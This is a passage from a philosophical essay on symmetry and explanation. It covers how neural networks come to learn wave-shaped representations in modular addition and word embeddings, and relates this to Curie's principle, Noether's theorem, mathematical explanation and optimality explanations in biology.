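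Covering all the frequencies lowers the network's loss. A single neuron's contribution has a peak at the right answer, a + b, mixed with errors that depend on the neuron's frequency and phase. When the network adds up contributions from neurons with evenly spread frequencies and phases, most of the errors cancel, leaving the peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. He et al. compared hand-built networks of 128 neurons with the same weight sizes. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and less than a trillionth with all eleven.

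However, this benefit doesn't explain the coverage. In the small-weight equations, each neuron develops independently of the others, so no neuron moves to a frequency because the network lacks it. With hundreds of neurons, chance alone makes a missing frequency extremely unlikely.

Each neuron starts to favour one frequency early in training, even in networks that learn the rule late. He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the sums with strong weight decay. The network first memorised these sums and only much later generalised to sums it had not seen in either order, a delay that researchers call grokking. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, a dominant frequency was already emerging in each neuron, along with noise at the other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise, a process that continued past step 10,000. The later training therefore mostly sharpened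 a pattern that originated in the starting weights.

### When relabelling can't make the outcomes equal

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extended the analysis from addition to any finite group. The network receives two operations and must predict their combination. Using an approximation that is accurate while the network's outputs are small, they proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation and its mirror image, if different. For modular addition, this is a single frequency.

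They also proved that, for groups of odd size in which order doesn't matter, a uniformly random start makes every frequency above zero equally likely. This includes addition modulo 15, where relabelling can't explain the result. Multiplying by a factor is reversible only if the factor shares no divisor above 1 with 15, and no such factor turns frequency 1 into frequency 3 or 5. Yet in a network of 1,024 neurons trained on this task, all the frequencies were about equally common. While the outputs are small, all frequencies obey the same equations, so training has more symmetry at this stage than the task itself. A random starting point on a sphere also has no preferred direction, so no frequency is favoured.

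The theorem doesn't cover addition modulo 12, because the alternating pattern, frequency 6, is its own mirror image.

If the order of a group's operations matters, even perfectly random starting weights can bias which representations a network learns. One such group consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. Its irreducible representations have different dimensions, and no relabelling turns a small one into a large one. Training increases a quantity that He and colleagues call energy. In the experiments, high-dimensional representations were more common, even though low-dimensional ones can reach higher energies. Random starting weights give a representation of dimension d a typical squared strength proportional to d, and this initial advantage outweighed the difference in attainable energy.

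### Unequal strengths in the input code

The way the data encode the numbers can also break the tie between frequencies. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) encoded each number a as a fixed pattern shifted by a places. A pattern with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere contains all frequencies equally. For p = 20, they instead used a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5.

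A network of 18 neurons learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. The loss stayed nearly flat before each frequency appeared, then dropped suddenly. The size of each drop is proportional to the square of the frequency's strength, so the three frequencies account for about 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the total reduction. The theory also gives a minimum wait before each drop. This wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength multiplies it by eight, other things being equal.

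This uses Curie's principle as a diagnostic tool. If networks regularly learn one frequency before another, and the task treats the two alike, something else in the set-up must differ between them. This reasoning works for frequencies 1 and 3, because multiplication by 3 turns 1 into 3. It doesn't work for frequency 5, because 20 is not prime and no reversible multiplication can turn 5 into 1 or 3. The unequal strengths rank all three frequencies, and so play a similar role to the kernel of the months.

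Kunin and colleagues claim that a neuron at the start of training can settle only on the strongest frequency, so the starting weights would have no influence over which frequency it learns. Their formula seems to allow other outcomes. It scores a neuron by adding one term for each frequency, each the product of two components from the input weights and one from the output weights. Take a neuron with only frequency 3 and mix in a small amount ε of frequency 1, keeping the overall size of the weights the same. The term for frequency 3 falls in proportion to ε², while the term for frequency 1 rises only in proportion to ε³. For small ε the score therefore falls, so a neuron can settle at frequency 3 even if that is not the strongest frequency. The starting weights may therefore still determine the frequency of an individual neuron. Neurons with the strongest frequency grow sooner, and this is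 enough to explain the order in which the network learns.

The ordering by strength also occurs in tasks other than adding two numbers. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compute the combined result of a sequence of operations, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They proved that two-layer networks with nearly zero starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly the input code contains each one.

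The number of neurons a two-layer network needs to do this grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A recurrent network, which processes the sequence one operation at a time, avoids this exponential growth, and so does a deeper network that combines neighbouring operations in pairs.

### Does training have to find the waves?

All of these results describe the weights in terms of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that showing a network can add using waves doesn't show that training must find this method. They also criticise He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition for assuming that waves are the right way to break down the weights.

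The general point is correct, and it also applies to proofs that wave-shaped weights give the widest margin between right and wrong answers, because training need not reach a best solution. The criticism is weaker against He and colleagues. We can write any list of weights as a sum of waves, so doing this assumes nothing about where training will end up, and they then prove that one frequency comes to dominate. They leave open why anyone should try waves rather than some other set of patterns.

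Wang and colleagues answer this from the training data. They work out which statistics of the data affect the first steps of training and call them probability signatures. In modular addition, every answer is equally likely given a alone, so the useful statistic is the joint probability of b and the answer, given a. The table of these probabilities has equal entries wherever the answer is b + a and zeros everywhere else, so it is a shift by a places. All shifts have the waves as eigenvectors, for the same reason the months' table does, but here the algebra applies to the steps of training.

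For each nonzero frequency, let u and v be its components in the two sets of input weights and w its component in the output weights. These are complex numbers, which record strength and phase together, and a star reverses the phase. While the weights are small,

du/dt ≈ Cwv* − λu
dv/dt ≈ Cwu* − λv
dw/dt ≈ Cuv − λw

where C is a constant and λ is the rate of weight decay. No frequency affects any other. The product terms make a frequency grow, and weight decay shrinks it. A frequency whose starting components are too weak or poorly aligned shrinks away before it can take off, and the first to take off dominates the neuron.

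Their experiments also show that the data do not guarantee that a network will learn to add. They trained networks on 80 per cent of the sums, with random answers for a tenth of the training examples, and changed only the weight decay. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training examples, including those with random answers, and got no unseen sums right. At 0.0001 it still learned the random answers but also got almost all unseen sums right, and at 0.0005 it generalised without learning the random answers. At 0.001 training failed. The symmetry of addition was the same in all four cases, so it can't explain by itself why a network learned to add.

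The derivation assumes small starting weights and, in its exact form, a complete set of correct sums. If sums are missing or incorrect, the signatures are only approximately shifts, and Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error. Within these limits, the symmetry of the data explains why each wave develops separately, and the starting weights and weight decay determine which waves survive.

### What this means for one trained model

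The symmetry of modular addition can't explain why a particular neuron in a network trained on that task has frequency 7, because it applies equally to frequency 8. It can help explain which outcomes are possible and how likely each is. A full explanation has to mention the starting weights and, where relevant, the input code, the split between training and test sums, and the weight decay. Why the neuron has frequency 7 is therefore a causal question, even for someone who regards the theorem about waves as a mathematical explanation.

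Months co-occur less often the further apart they are in the year, so the text already ranks the frequencies. The starting weights aren't needed to explain why a model learns the calendar ring rather than a ring that jumps five months at a time. Models from four companies have the calendar ring, which suggests that it doesn't depend on particular starting weights. Training the same model several times on the same text, with different starting weights each time, would test this more directly. If the text were exactly symmetric, though, nothing in it could determine the angle of January in the model's many-dimensional space, and an explanation of that angle would have to mention the starting weights.

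Whether Curie's principle holds for training depends, as Norton would expect, on what we count as cause and effect. If the cause is the data alone and the effect is one network's weights, the principle fails. If we add the starting weights to the cause, it holds, but only because the cause now includes the asymmetry. If the effect is the distribution over trained networks, it holds under the two conditions on the learning rule and the starting weights. "The months are on a circle because the text is cyclic" can therefore be a good explanation of the ring in Gemma 2 2B if it includes the kernel and the training process. It doesn't explain why Gemma has these particular weights rather than a rotated set that would encode the same ring.

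## Counterfactual dependence on symmetry and the direction of explanation

Curie's principle helps us work out which symmetries an effect inherits from its causes, but not when a symmetry explains something. In *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, French and Saatsi (2018) address this second question by extending Woodward's account of causation. They hold that a symmetry explains a result when the result depends on it, so that we can infer how the result would have changed if the symmetry had been different. This counterfactual dependence can be causal but need not be.

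### The balance and the white dwarf

French and Saatsi's simplest example is a balance, such as a see-saw, that stays level under equal forces on its two arms because the turning forces cancel. The explanation can leave out how large the forces are and mention only the symmetry between the two sides. French and Saatsi count this explanation as causal because we can push harder on one arm and the balance will tip.

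By physical law, a balance that starts at rest stays level if and only if the net turning force is zero, so we can infer equal forces from a level balance as well as the reverse. But the forces explain the position, and not the other way around, because we can change the position by changing the forces but can't make the forces equal by changing only the position.

Their main example of a non-causal explanation comes from quantum physics. Electrons are indistinguishable, and swapping two of them reverses the sign of their wave function, the quantity that determines the probability of each arrangement:

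ψ(a, b) = −ψ(b, a)

If both electrons are in the same state a, then ψ(a, a) = −ψ(a, a), so ψ(a, a) must be zero. Two electrons are therefore never in the same state, which is the Pauli exclusion principle.

The Pauli exclusion principle explains why some dying stars stop collapsing. When a star of less than about four times the sun's mass runs out of fuel, gravity compresses it into a white dwarf roughly the size of the Earth. As the star shrinks, its electrons fill the lowest energy levels, and further contraction forces them into higher ones. This creates a resistance to compression that eventually balances gravity. If electrons were bosons, particles whose wave function stays the same when two of them are swapped, any number of them could share a state and the collapse would not stop.

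So the result depends on the symmetry. French and Saatsi argue that this dependence isn't causal, because the exclusion principle limits the possible states of everything in the universe. It makes no sense to speak of intervening on the principle the way we might push on one arm of a balance.

David Lewis had described the white dwarf in a similar way. He thought nothing caused the collapse to stop, because the star had run out of states to collapse into. Bradford Skow replied in 2014 that electrons never run out of states, since there are infinitely many at higher energies. The star stops shrinking when its outward pressure balances gravity, and this is an ordinary causal explanation. The pressure doesn't come from any force between the electrons, but Skow argues that it doesn't have to. In modern statistical physics, he says, pressure is a system's disposition to transfer volume to another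 body, whatever the disposition is based on.

French and Saatsi doubt that such a transfer is causal, because none of the four known forces produces it. They also defend Lewis's claim about states. Given the star's gravity and its number of electrons, the exclusion principle does rule out a smaller radius.

However, they rely on table salt rather than the star. The energy needed to separate a sodium ion from a chloride ion includes a term that comes from the exclusion principle and not from a force, and in this case there is no statistical notion of pressure to support a causal reading.

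But salt is a weaker example of counterfactual dependence. French and Saatsi point out that without the exclusion principle there would be no sodium or chloride ions, so we learn little about how the solubility of salt depends on the principle. For the white dwarf, we can say what would have happened without it. So their most informative example, the white dwarf, is also the one with a plausible causal reading.

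### The symmetry of a text

By French and Saatsi's test, the circle of months is much more like the balance than the white dwarf. The symmetry belongs to a particular body of text and results from how people happen to write, and anyone with a copy of the text can change it by editing the text. We could randomise the month names or rewrite articles so that January usually appears near July. Such an intervention makes sense even if nobody has carried it out and trained a new model. The experiment that deleted the month-to-month counts shows that the edit would probably have to change the months' links with other seasonal words.

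However, a balance tips at the slightest inequality, whereas the months stay in order despite the irregularities at "May". Only the regularity of the ring depends on exact symmetry; its prominence depends on the kernel.

A defender of the mathematical reading could reply that we can edit the text but not the link between shift invariance and waves. Saatsi (2018), in *A Pluralist Account of Non-Causal Explanations in Science and Mathematics*, argues similarly about Lange's strawberries. The number of strawberries may be a cause of the mother's failure to divide them evenly among her children, but its connection to that failure is more necessary than any causal law, so the explanation can still be non-causal. Saatsi suggests that an explanation is distinctively mathematical only if this connection is mathematically necessary.

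The reply would also make the explanation of the see-saw's balance non-causal, yet French and Saatsi count it as causal. That explanation also includes a link we can't change, since two equal and opposite quantities add up to zero whatever anyone does to the see-saw. So one such link isn't enough to make an explanation non-causal.

The example of the months also fails Saatsi's condition. The connection between the text and the circle includes training, and the data don't always determine a network's representations, as Saxe and colleagues found in networks that started with large weights. Only the narrower question about the components of the Wikipedia table meets the condition.

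### Where the mathematics helps

*Explanatory Abstractions* (Jansson and Saatsi, 2019) uses the bridges of Königsberg to test whether mathematics explains a result by showing what it depends on or by showing that it is independent of physical details. The paper considers towns with four islands and at most two bridges between any pair. A king's staff could try every such layout and find, without graph theory, that a round trip crossing each bridge once is possible exactly when every island has an even number of bridges.

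This finding is as independent of building materials and the laws of physics as Euler's theorem is. The king could also use it to work out how to change his town so that he can make the trip. But it explains less than the theorem, because it doesn't cover larger towns. Jansson and Saatsi conclude that explanatory power comes from the range of questions we can answer about what would happen if things were different.

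The comparison is slightly imperfect because Euler's theorem adds a proof as well as a wider range. A person who has tried every layout knows which ones work but may not understand why. Someone who thinks that the explanation comes from necessity could say that the proof provides this understanding.

Still, their point applies well to the months. Knowing that the components are waves lets us answer few questions about other texts, since this holds for every shift-invariant table. The formula for the eigenvalues lets us answer many more, because it gives the size of each wave for any kernel. If Jansson and Saatsi are right, this formula provides most of the explanation by relating the circle to features of the text that we could change.

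### Noether's theorem

Explanations based on dependence need a direction, and physicists and philosophers have long argued about the direction of explanation in Noether's theorem. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, under suitable conditions, each continuous symmetry of a physical system corresponds to a conserved quantity, one that stays constant over time. For example, energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times.

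Take a planet of mass m moving in a plane around a perfectly round star. Let r be its distance from the star and φ its angle around it. The Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

L = ½m(ṙ² + r²φ̇²) − V(r)

A dot means the rate of change. The equation of motion for the angle is

d(mr²φ̇)/dt = ∂L/∂φ

The potential V depends only on distance, so rotating the system leaves L unchanged and the right-hand side is zero. The angular momentum mr²φ̇ is therefore constant. Conversely, if the angular momentum is constant for every possible motion, the right-hand side must always be zero, so rotating the system leaves L unchanged.

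Harvey Brown and Peter Holland concluded in 2004 that neither the symmetry nor the conservation law explains the other. Both follow from the equations of motion, which contain the real physics.

French and Saatsi reply that we can sometimes infer in both directions even though the explanation runs in only one, as with the balance. If we flattened the star, the planet's angular momentum would be conserved around only one axis. But we can't change which quantities are conserved without changing the star or something else that affects the motion.

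Brown and Holland could accept all of this. Flattening the star changes the equations of motion, which changes both the symmetry and the conserved quantities, so the intervention doesn't show that one depends on the other.

French and Saatsi's argument is weaker still for the symmetries of the universe as a whole, because nobody can intervene on them. They suggest that physicists give these symmetries priority by analogy with smaller systems such as the planet. The analogy may explain why physicists do this, but it doesn't supply a direction of explanation, which in the smaller systems was supposed to come from interventions.

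### Laws about laws

Lange gives a different reason for putting symmetries first. He regards them as laws about laws, which restrict what the laws governing particular forces could be.

*Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (Lange 2011) illustrates the idea with Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on a submerged object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. We can derive the principle from the pressure of the fluid above and below the object. But this derivation assumes that fluid left alone stays at rest, so no force may start it circulating.

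Gravity and electricity may each fail to stir the fluid because of their own force laws, in which case their agreement would be a coincidence. But if energy conservation constrains all possible forces, it gives a single reason why none of them stirs the fluid, and energy would still be conserved if there were additional kinds of force. Lange doesn't claim that energy conservation is such a constraint, but says it would be one if, for instance, it followed from symmetries that would hold whatever forces existed.

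Lange argued in 2007 that symmetries are more stable than conservation laws. If force equaled mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, the laws could still be the same at all times and in all directions, but energy and angular momentum would not generally be conserved. He concludes from this difference in stability that symmetries explain conservation laws rather than the reverse.

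Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, objects that this argument uses "symmetry" in two senses, for a symmetry of the equations of motion and for a symmetry of the action, which is the integral of the Lagrangian over time. Noether's theorem relies on the second. But a symmetry of the action and the corresponding conservation law imply each other, so the symmetry is no more stable than the law it is meant to explain.

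In Lange's imaginary world, the equations of motion keep their symmetry, but that symmetry alone doesn't imply conservation. For example, rescaling a system can leave its equations unchanged while multiplying its action by a constant. Shi also argues that the equations' symmetry needn't be more stable than conservation. In a proposal by Eddy Keming Chen, the starting state of the universe is part of the laws, so the laws are not the same at all times, yet energy is still conserved. Chen's proposal is controversial, but Shi needs it only to show that energy conservation can hold without this symmetry. Neither the symmetry of the equations nor that of the action is both relevant to conservation and more stable than it.

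The explanation of the circle has a similar ambiguity. Word2vec's training rule treats all words alike, whatever the text. If we swapped two words throughout the text, their vectors would also swap, apart from chance differences in the starting weights. This symmetry is stable, but it doesn't explain the circle, because it would still hold if the month names in the text were randomised. The shift invariance of the text helps to explain the circle, but it would disappear if people wrote differently. As with Shi's two symmetries, neither is both stable and enough to give the result. An account in terms of laws about laws therefore doesn't show why the explanation runs from the text to the circle.

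### Explanations in reverse

The problem of direction also affects Lange's account of mathematical explanation. Craver and Povich (2017) argue in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that the account doesn't capture the direction of explanation in each of his examples.

Suppose a mother has shared her strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. It follows mathematically that she did not have 23. But the sharing doesn't explain why she didn't have 23; the explanation may be that she bought 24.

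*The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* (Fraser, 2026) reverses the Königsberg example. In an imaginary town with six bridges, people regularly take walks that cross every bridge exactly once. By Euler's theorem, the number of landmasses with an odd number of bridges must be zero or two. But these walks don't explain why the town has that layout.

Lange replies that a mathematical explanation must start from essential features of the situation, and having been crossed isn't an essential feature of an arrangement of bridges. Fraser responds by changing the premise from "people have crossed the bridges" to "people can cross the bridges". If such a walk were impossible, the arrangement would have to be different, so the possibility of the walk looks as essential as the number of bridges at each landmass. Lange would need a reason to count only the number of bridges as essential, and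 the same reason would have to rule out every other reversal. The philosopher Mary Leng accepts that some mathematical explanations run both ways, but Fraser thinks an explanation must have a direction.

Counterfactual accounts face the same difficulty. If the number of the mother's strawberries had been divisible by three, she would have had a different number of them, so the dependence seems to run both ways. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that these accounts need more than counterfactual dependence to give explanations a direction. Whatever gives causal explanations their direction may not work for non-causal ones. He concludes that several recent accounts, including those of French and Saatsi and of Jansson and Saatsi, fail to meet this challenge.

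Jansson and Saatsi's defence is that one fact can fix another without the reverse being true. Having 23 strawberries fixes that they can't be divided evenly by three, but that fact doesn't fix the number, which could also be 22 or 25. To change whether the strawberries can be divided evenly by three, we have to change how many there are.

This works for the strawberries because it relates a specific number to a general property. Fraser objects that Euler's theorem relates two general properties: the number of landmasses with an odd number of bridges, and whether the walk is possible. Each property determines the other, but neither determines the exact layout of the bridges. We can change either property only by moving, adding or removing bridges, so both depend on the layout rather than on each other.

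Fraser is right about the theorem. Jansson and Saatsi could say instead that the exact layout explains whether the walk is possible, since whether the walk is possible doesn't determine the exact layout. But then the walk's possibility depends on the layout, and the theorem only helps us work out the layout's consequences.

### From the circle back to the text

Word embeddings are a good test of this idea about fixing. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the dot products of a perfectly trained embedding equal the entries of the co-occurrence matrix, so the matrix is shift invariant if and only if the embedding's geometry is. This equivalence would also let us say that the months are cyclic in the text because they are cyclic in the embedding, which is absurd when people wrote the text before anyone trained the embedding.

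The idea that the explaining fact fixes the other, but not the reverse, doesn't rule this out, because here the table and the geometry fix each other. With fewer dimensions, it does give a direction. Take the compass points with entries of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites, and keep only the three strongest components. A table with entries of 1.1, 0.4 and 0.2 gives exactly the same embedding:

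| C(0), C(1), C(2) | Constant pattern | Slow pair | Alternating pattern (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 |

The table determines the geometry, but not vice versa. This asymmetry isn't what gives the explanation its direction, because it disappears when we add a fourth dimension. Even then, training still adjusts the vectors to fit the text.

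Even with all four dimensions, the reversal can fail if some eigenvalues are negative. Suppose neighbours still have an entry of 0.5, and north and south still have 1 with themselves and 0.1 with each other, but east and west now have 0.1 with themselves and 1 with each other. This table isn't shift invariant, because east and west co-occur more than north and south. Its eigenvalues are 2.1, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.9. With suitable starting values, word2vec's word vectors reproduce the table with −0.9 changed to 0.9, which is the symmetric table in the first row above. A regular geometry can therefore come from an irregular text. The Wikipedia table also has negative eigenvalues, so the exact reversal is an idealised case.

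### The direction that training supplies

In the idealised case, the causal order of training still distinguishes the explanation from its reversal. If we edit the text and train again, the vectors change, but editing the vectors doesn't change the text they came from. We found the direction of explanation for the balance in the same way, and this method doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

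It also deals with Fraser's objection. In Königsberg, a single layout determines both how many landmasses have an odd number of bridges and whether the walk is possible. An embedding, however, is separate from its training text. The table is symmetric because of the counts in the text, and the geometry is symmetric because of the positions of the vectors, which training causally connects to those counts. Lange's challenge to counterfactual accounts concerns non-causal explanations, so it doesn't apply here.

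The direction of explanation depends on what causes what, so it could be different for a different text. Suppose a language model writes thousands of articles. Its representations of the months may affect which months it mentions together, and therefore the co-occurrence table for those articles. This is plausible because Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers to calendar sums by moving a month's representation around the circle. The geometry of the representations could then be part of the explanation of the articles' statistics. If another model were trained on these articles, the explanation of its circle would again start with the statistics.

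### What remains for the matrix question

The matrix question doesn't involve text or training, so it has no causal order to give it a direction. The theorem that answers it also has a converse. Suppose a table's components are sines and cosines, and each sine has the same eigenvalue λ as its matching cosine. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the length of the cycle, the pair contributes

λ(cos θi cos θj + sin θi sin θj) = λ cos(θ(i − j))

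to the entry for items i and j. This depends only on the distance between them. The constant and alternating patterns also contribute amounts that depend only on distance, so the whole table is shift invariant.

Shift invariance and this pattern of components therefore imply each other, so we can't intervene on one without changing the other. Jansson and Saatsi's idea about fixing doesn't help, since each fixes the other.

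Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, proposes that an explanation's theoretical context can give it a direction. For the matrix question, the direction would then depend on where the theory starts. Storan and colleagues start with a group of symmetries and derive the components, but another mathematician could define a class of tables by their components and derive the symmetry.

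Fraser's own solution gives the theorem a more specific role. A theorem can show that two physical facts depend on the same things, so if we already know what one depends on, we learn what the other depends on too. For example, we have some idea why the Wikipedia table is roughly shift invariant, which is that people mention different things at different times of year. The theorem shows that the table's wave-shaped components have the same source.

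On this account, neither the symmetry of the table nor the shape of its components is the source of the other. We explain the components by the symmetry because we understood the symmetry first. Fraser's solution covers physical facts such as the counts in Wikipedia, so it doesn't give a direction of explanation for the purely mathematical question about all shift-invariant matrices. The proof still answers that question by showing why the components must be waves. But it doesn't show why the text explains the circle and not the other way round, so anyone who makes that claim about a trained model also needs the causal account of training.

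## Optimality explanation in biology and in trained networks

If almost any starting weights lead to the same ring of months, a causal account of training may not need to trace the route that one network took. It may be enough to say that the ring is the best fit to the text and that training finds the best fit. Biologists often explain traits this way, by showing that a trait is the best available and that evolution would have reached it from many starting points. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal, and about what they need besides a proof that something is best.

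### Fisher's sex ratio

In many species about half the adults are male. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained this in 1930 by counting grandchildren. Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average three children each and the females two. A parent can therefore expect more grandchildren from a son than from a daughter, so a tendency to have sons spreads and the share of males rises. When females are scarce, a tendency to have daughters spreads instead. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal, so selection pushes the population towards equality.

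This assumes that sons and daughters require the same resources from their parents. More generally, if a son requires C₁ and a daughter requires C₂, the share of sons settles at C₂/(C₁ + C₂). If sons took twice as much food to raise as daughters, a third of the offspring would be male.

Sober (1983) argued in *Equilibrium explanation* that Fisher's explanation isn't causal. A causal explanation would describe some earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present one. Fisher's argument mentions no particular earlier state, and shows that the ratio would have ended up equal in any of a wide range of histories.

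Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, replies that Sober was looking for the wrong cause. The cause of today's ratio is that the population was never all male or all female. The ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be the cause, because almost any other value would have had the same result. Fisher's argument explains why having both sexes should lead to equal numbers. Skow calls this a second-level reason, meaning a reason why something else is a reason. If Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it, the window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw is the reason why Joan's catch mattered, but it isn't a reason why the window is intact.

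The equations for word2vec have the same structure as Fisher's argument. The variance of the vectors along a component approaches that component's eigenvalue from any positive starting value. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, much as a population without males can't acquire any. On Skow's view, the ring's causes would include the pattern in the text and training's nonzero starting point. The theorem about waves would be a second-level reason, explaining why text with that pattern leads to a ring.

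### Do optimality models describe causes?

A standard example of an optimality model concerns dung flies. Male dung flies mate for 36 minutes on average, and the biologist G. A. Parker asked why. A male spends about 156 minutes per mating on searching for a female and on guarding her afterwards. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and it delays the search for the next female. If mating for c minutes fertilises G(c) eggs, the best c is the one that maximises

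G(c) / (156 + c)

With the curve that Parker measured, this is 41 minutes, which is fairly close to the observed time.

Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that such models explain without representing causes. They usually assume an infinite population, offspring that inherit their parents' behaviour exactly, and an environment that never changes. No real population is like this, so Rice concludes that the models give little accurate information about what happened in any of them. They describe a trade-off, which is not an event or process that comes before the result. Rice also doubts that we could intervene on the trade-off, since nobody can alter the principle that time spent on one task isn't available for another.

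Although nobody can intervene on that principle, it is possible to intervene on the 156 minutes. If females were easier to find, searching would take less time and the best mating time would be shorter. A biologist could keep flies at a higher density for many generations and see whether mating times fell. Woodward's account treats this kind of dependence as causal. As with the see-saw, an explanation can be causal even if nobody can change one of its links.

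Rice's argument about generality is stronger. A model that leaves out the history of one population applies to others with different histories, and it shows that the history made no difference. A biologist who wants to know why equal sex ratios are so common needs this information, and a full history of one species wouldn't provide it. The regularity question about the ring is similar.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik accepts the value of generality but thinks optimality models are causal. In her view, they describe one real part of the causal process, natural selection, and leave out the rest, such as genetics. She proposed a test in 2007 for when this is acceptable. If E is the event to be explained, C is the full set of its causes and C_expl is the set that the explanation mentions, an adequate explanation satisfies

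Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C)

and adding any one of the omitted causes should make little difference too. Potochnik relies on a mathematical result by Eshel and Feldman, who showed that long-term evolution tends towards a local optimum under a wide range of genetic systems. Where this holds, leaving out the genetics hardly changes the probability of the outcome.

We can apply her test to networks. Suppose E is the fact that an embedding places the months in calendar order. The text, the training rule and the small size of the starting weights already make E very likely, so adding the exact starting weights changes its probability little. Now suppose E is the fact that a certain neuron, in a network trained on addition modulo 23, has frequency 7. The symmetry of the task gives E a probability of 1/11. Adding the neuron's starting weights can move that probability close to 0 or 1, so an explanation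 that omits them is inadequate.

But probability can't be the whole test. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, objects that a model can predict an outcome correctly without describing anything that brought it about. Independent evidence must show that the model's assumptions are true of the system. This seems right, so a match between a predicted ring and an observed one doesn't establish how the ring came about.

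Târziu (2019), in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism*, finds a gap in Rice's argument. Potochnik called optimality models explanatory on the grounds that they describe causes. Rice argues that they don't describe causes, and concludes that they must explain in some other way. But if Rice is right about causes, Potochnik's reason for calling the models explanatory no longer holds, and it would be just as natural to conclude that they don't explain at all. Târziu doesn't accept the reply that biologists treat the models as explanations, because biologists don't all agree about this, and majorities of scientists have been wrong before, as they were about continental drift.

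Rice's 2013 paper does give positive reasons for calling the models explanatory, including the information they provide about how the outcome depends on trade-offs. Târziu denies that these reasons fill the gap. Whoever is right, the mathematical reading of the ring risks the same gap, because showing that a theorem about waves mentions no causes doesn't show that it explains why a network has a ring.

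### The honeycomb

The cells of a honeycomb are hexagons, which divide up a surface efficiently. A cell with an area of one square centimetre needs walls totalling 4.56 centimetres if it is an equilateral triangle, 4 centimetres if it is a square and 3.72 if it is a regular hexagon. These are the only regular polygons that fill a surface without gaps. In 1999 the mathematician Thomas Hales proved the much stronger honeycomb conjecture, that no way of dividing a plane into cells of equal area, however irregular, has less wall than the hexagonal one.

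In 2008, Aidan Lyon and Mark Colyvan used the honeycomb theorem as a mathematical explanation of why bees build hexagonal combs. Bees that use less wax have more energy for other things, so selection favours the most economical comb, which the theorem shows is hexagonal.

Räz (2020), in *The Silent Hexagon*, compares this with three other accounts and finds it the least convincing. Real cells have depth, and three rhombuses close each one at the bottom, so a theorem about the plane doesn't apply to them. In 1964 László Fejes Tóth proved that two hexagons and two rhombuses would always close the cell with less surface. The saving is under 0.35 per cent of the area of the opening. Perhaps it isn't worth the extra precision, or perhaps bees can't achieve it. Either way, the bees' cell is not the optimum for the problem Fejes Tóth posed.

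The bees' pattern may be the optimum for another problem. The physicists Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan trapped a double layer of equal soap bubbles between two glass plates. With little liquid in the foam, the bubbles met in the pattern that Fejes Tóth had described. When they added more liquid, the foam suddenly switched to the bees' pattern. So the foam's pattern depends on how thick the walls between bubbles are.

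The remaining accounts concern how insects build. In one, bees heat the wax until it flows around their closely packed bodies and settles into hexagons. Pirk and colleagues reported in 2004 that bees warm themselves to over 40 °C while building, as this account requires. Bauer and Bienefeld later measured the wax and never found it above 37.8 °C. Oriental hornets also build hexagonal cells, but from a mixture of gravel, fibres and saliva that melts only above 100 °C, so the account can't be true of them.

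The other account of how the cells are built is that insects use sound. A cell with a regular cross-section has pairs of resonances at the same frequency, for much the same reason that a sine and its matching cosine have equal eigenvalues. An insect that could hear the two frequencies merge would know that its cell was regular. It wouldn't know how many sides the cell had, but the only candidates are triangles, squares and hexagons, and hexagons need the least wall. If the insects do build this way, the relevant mathematics is the comparison of these three shapes rather than Hales's theorem. Baker (2015), in *Mathematical Explanation In Biology*, asks how to identify the mathematical properties that matter in such cases. Räz answers that we have to find out how the insects build.

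None of the four accounts is established, but Räz argues that the two about building are better candidates, because each has consequences that biologists can test, such as the temperature of the wax. We can't infer from the finished shape alone which optimisation took place, because hexagons are the most economical tiling and also result from packing circles as tightly as possible and then dividing up the gaps. Räz calls the hexagonal tiling a "multiply optimal structure".

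*Mathematical Explanation and the Biological Optimality Fallacy* (Wakil and Justus, 2017) makes a more general criticism. The fallacy is to assume that because a structure is mathematically optimal, its optimality drove selection and explains why the structure exists. Wakil and Justus find this fallacy in discussions of the honeycomb and of cicadas with prime-numbered life cycles.

### When being optimal explains something

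These disputes suggest three conditions on an optimality explanation. The optimum must be unique, because if other structures would have been equally good, being optimal can't explain why this one exists. The process must reach the optimum, which evolution and training don't always do. And the structure must exist because it is optimal, meaning that the process that produced it was sensitive to the quantity being optimised.

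The honeycomb shows that the last condition is separate from the other two. The hexagonal tiling is the unique best one, and bees build it. But if the hexagons come from warm wax flowing around packed bodies, they would appear whether or not saving wax benefited the bees.

The uniqueness condition is too strict. Two embeddings that differ only by a rotation fit the text equally well, but this doesn't undermine the explanation of the ring, because both contain it. There can be many optima, as long as they all share the feature we want to explain.

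### Word embeddings as best fits

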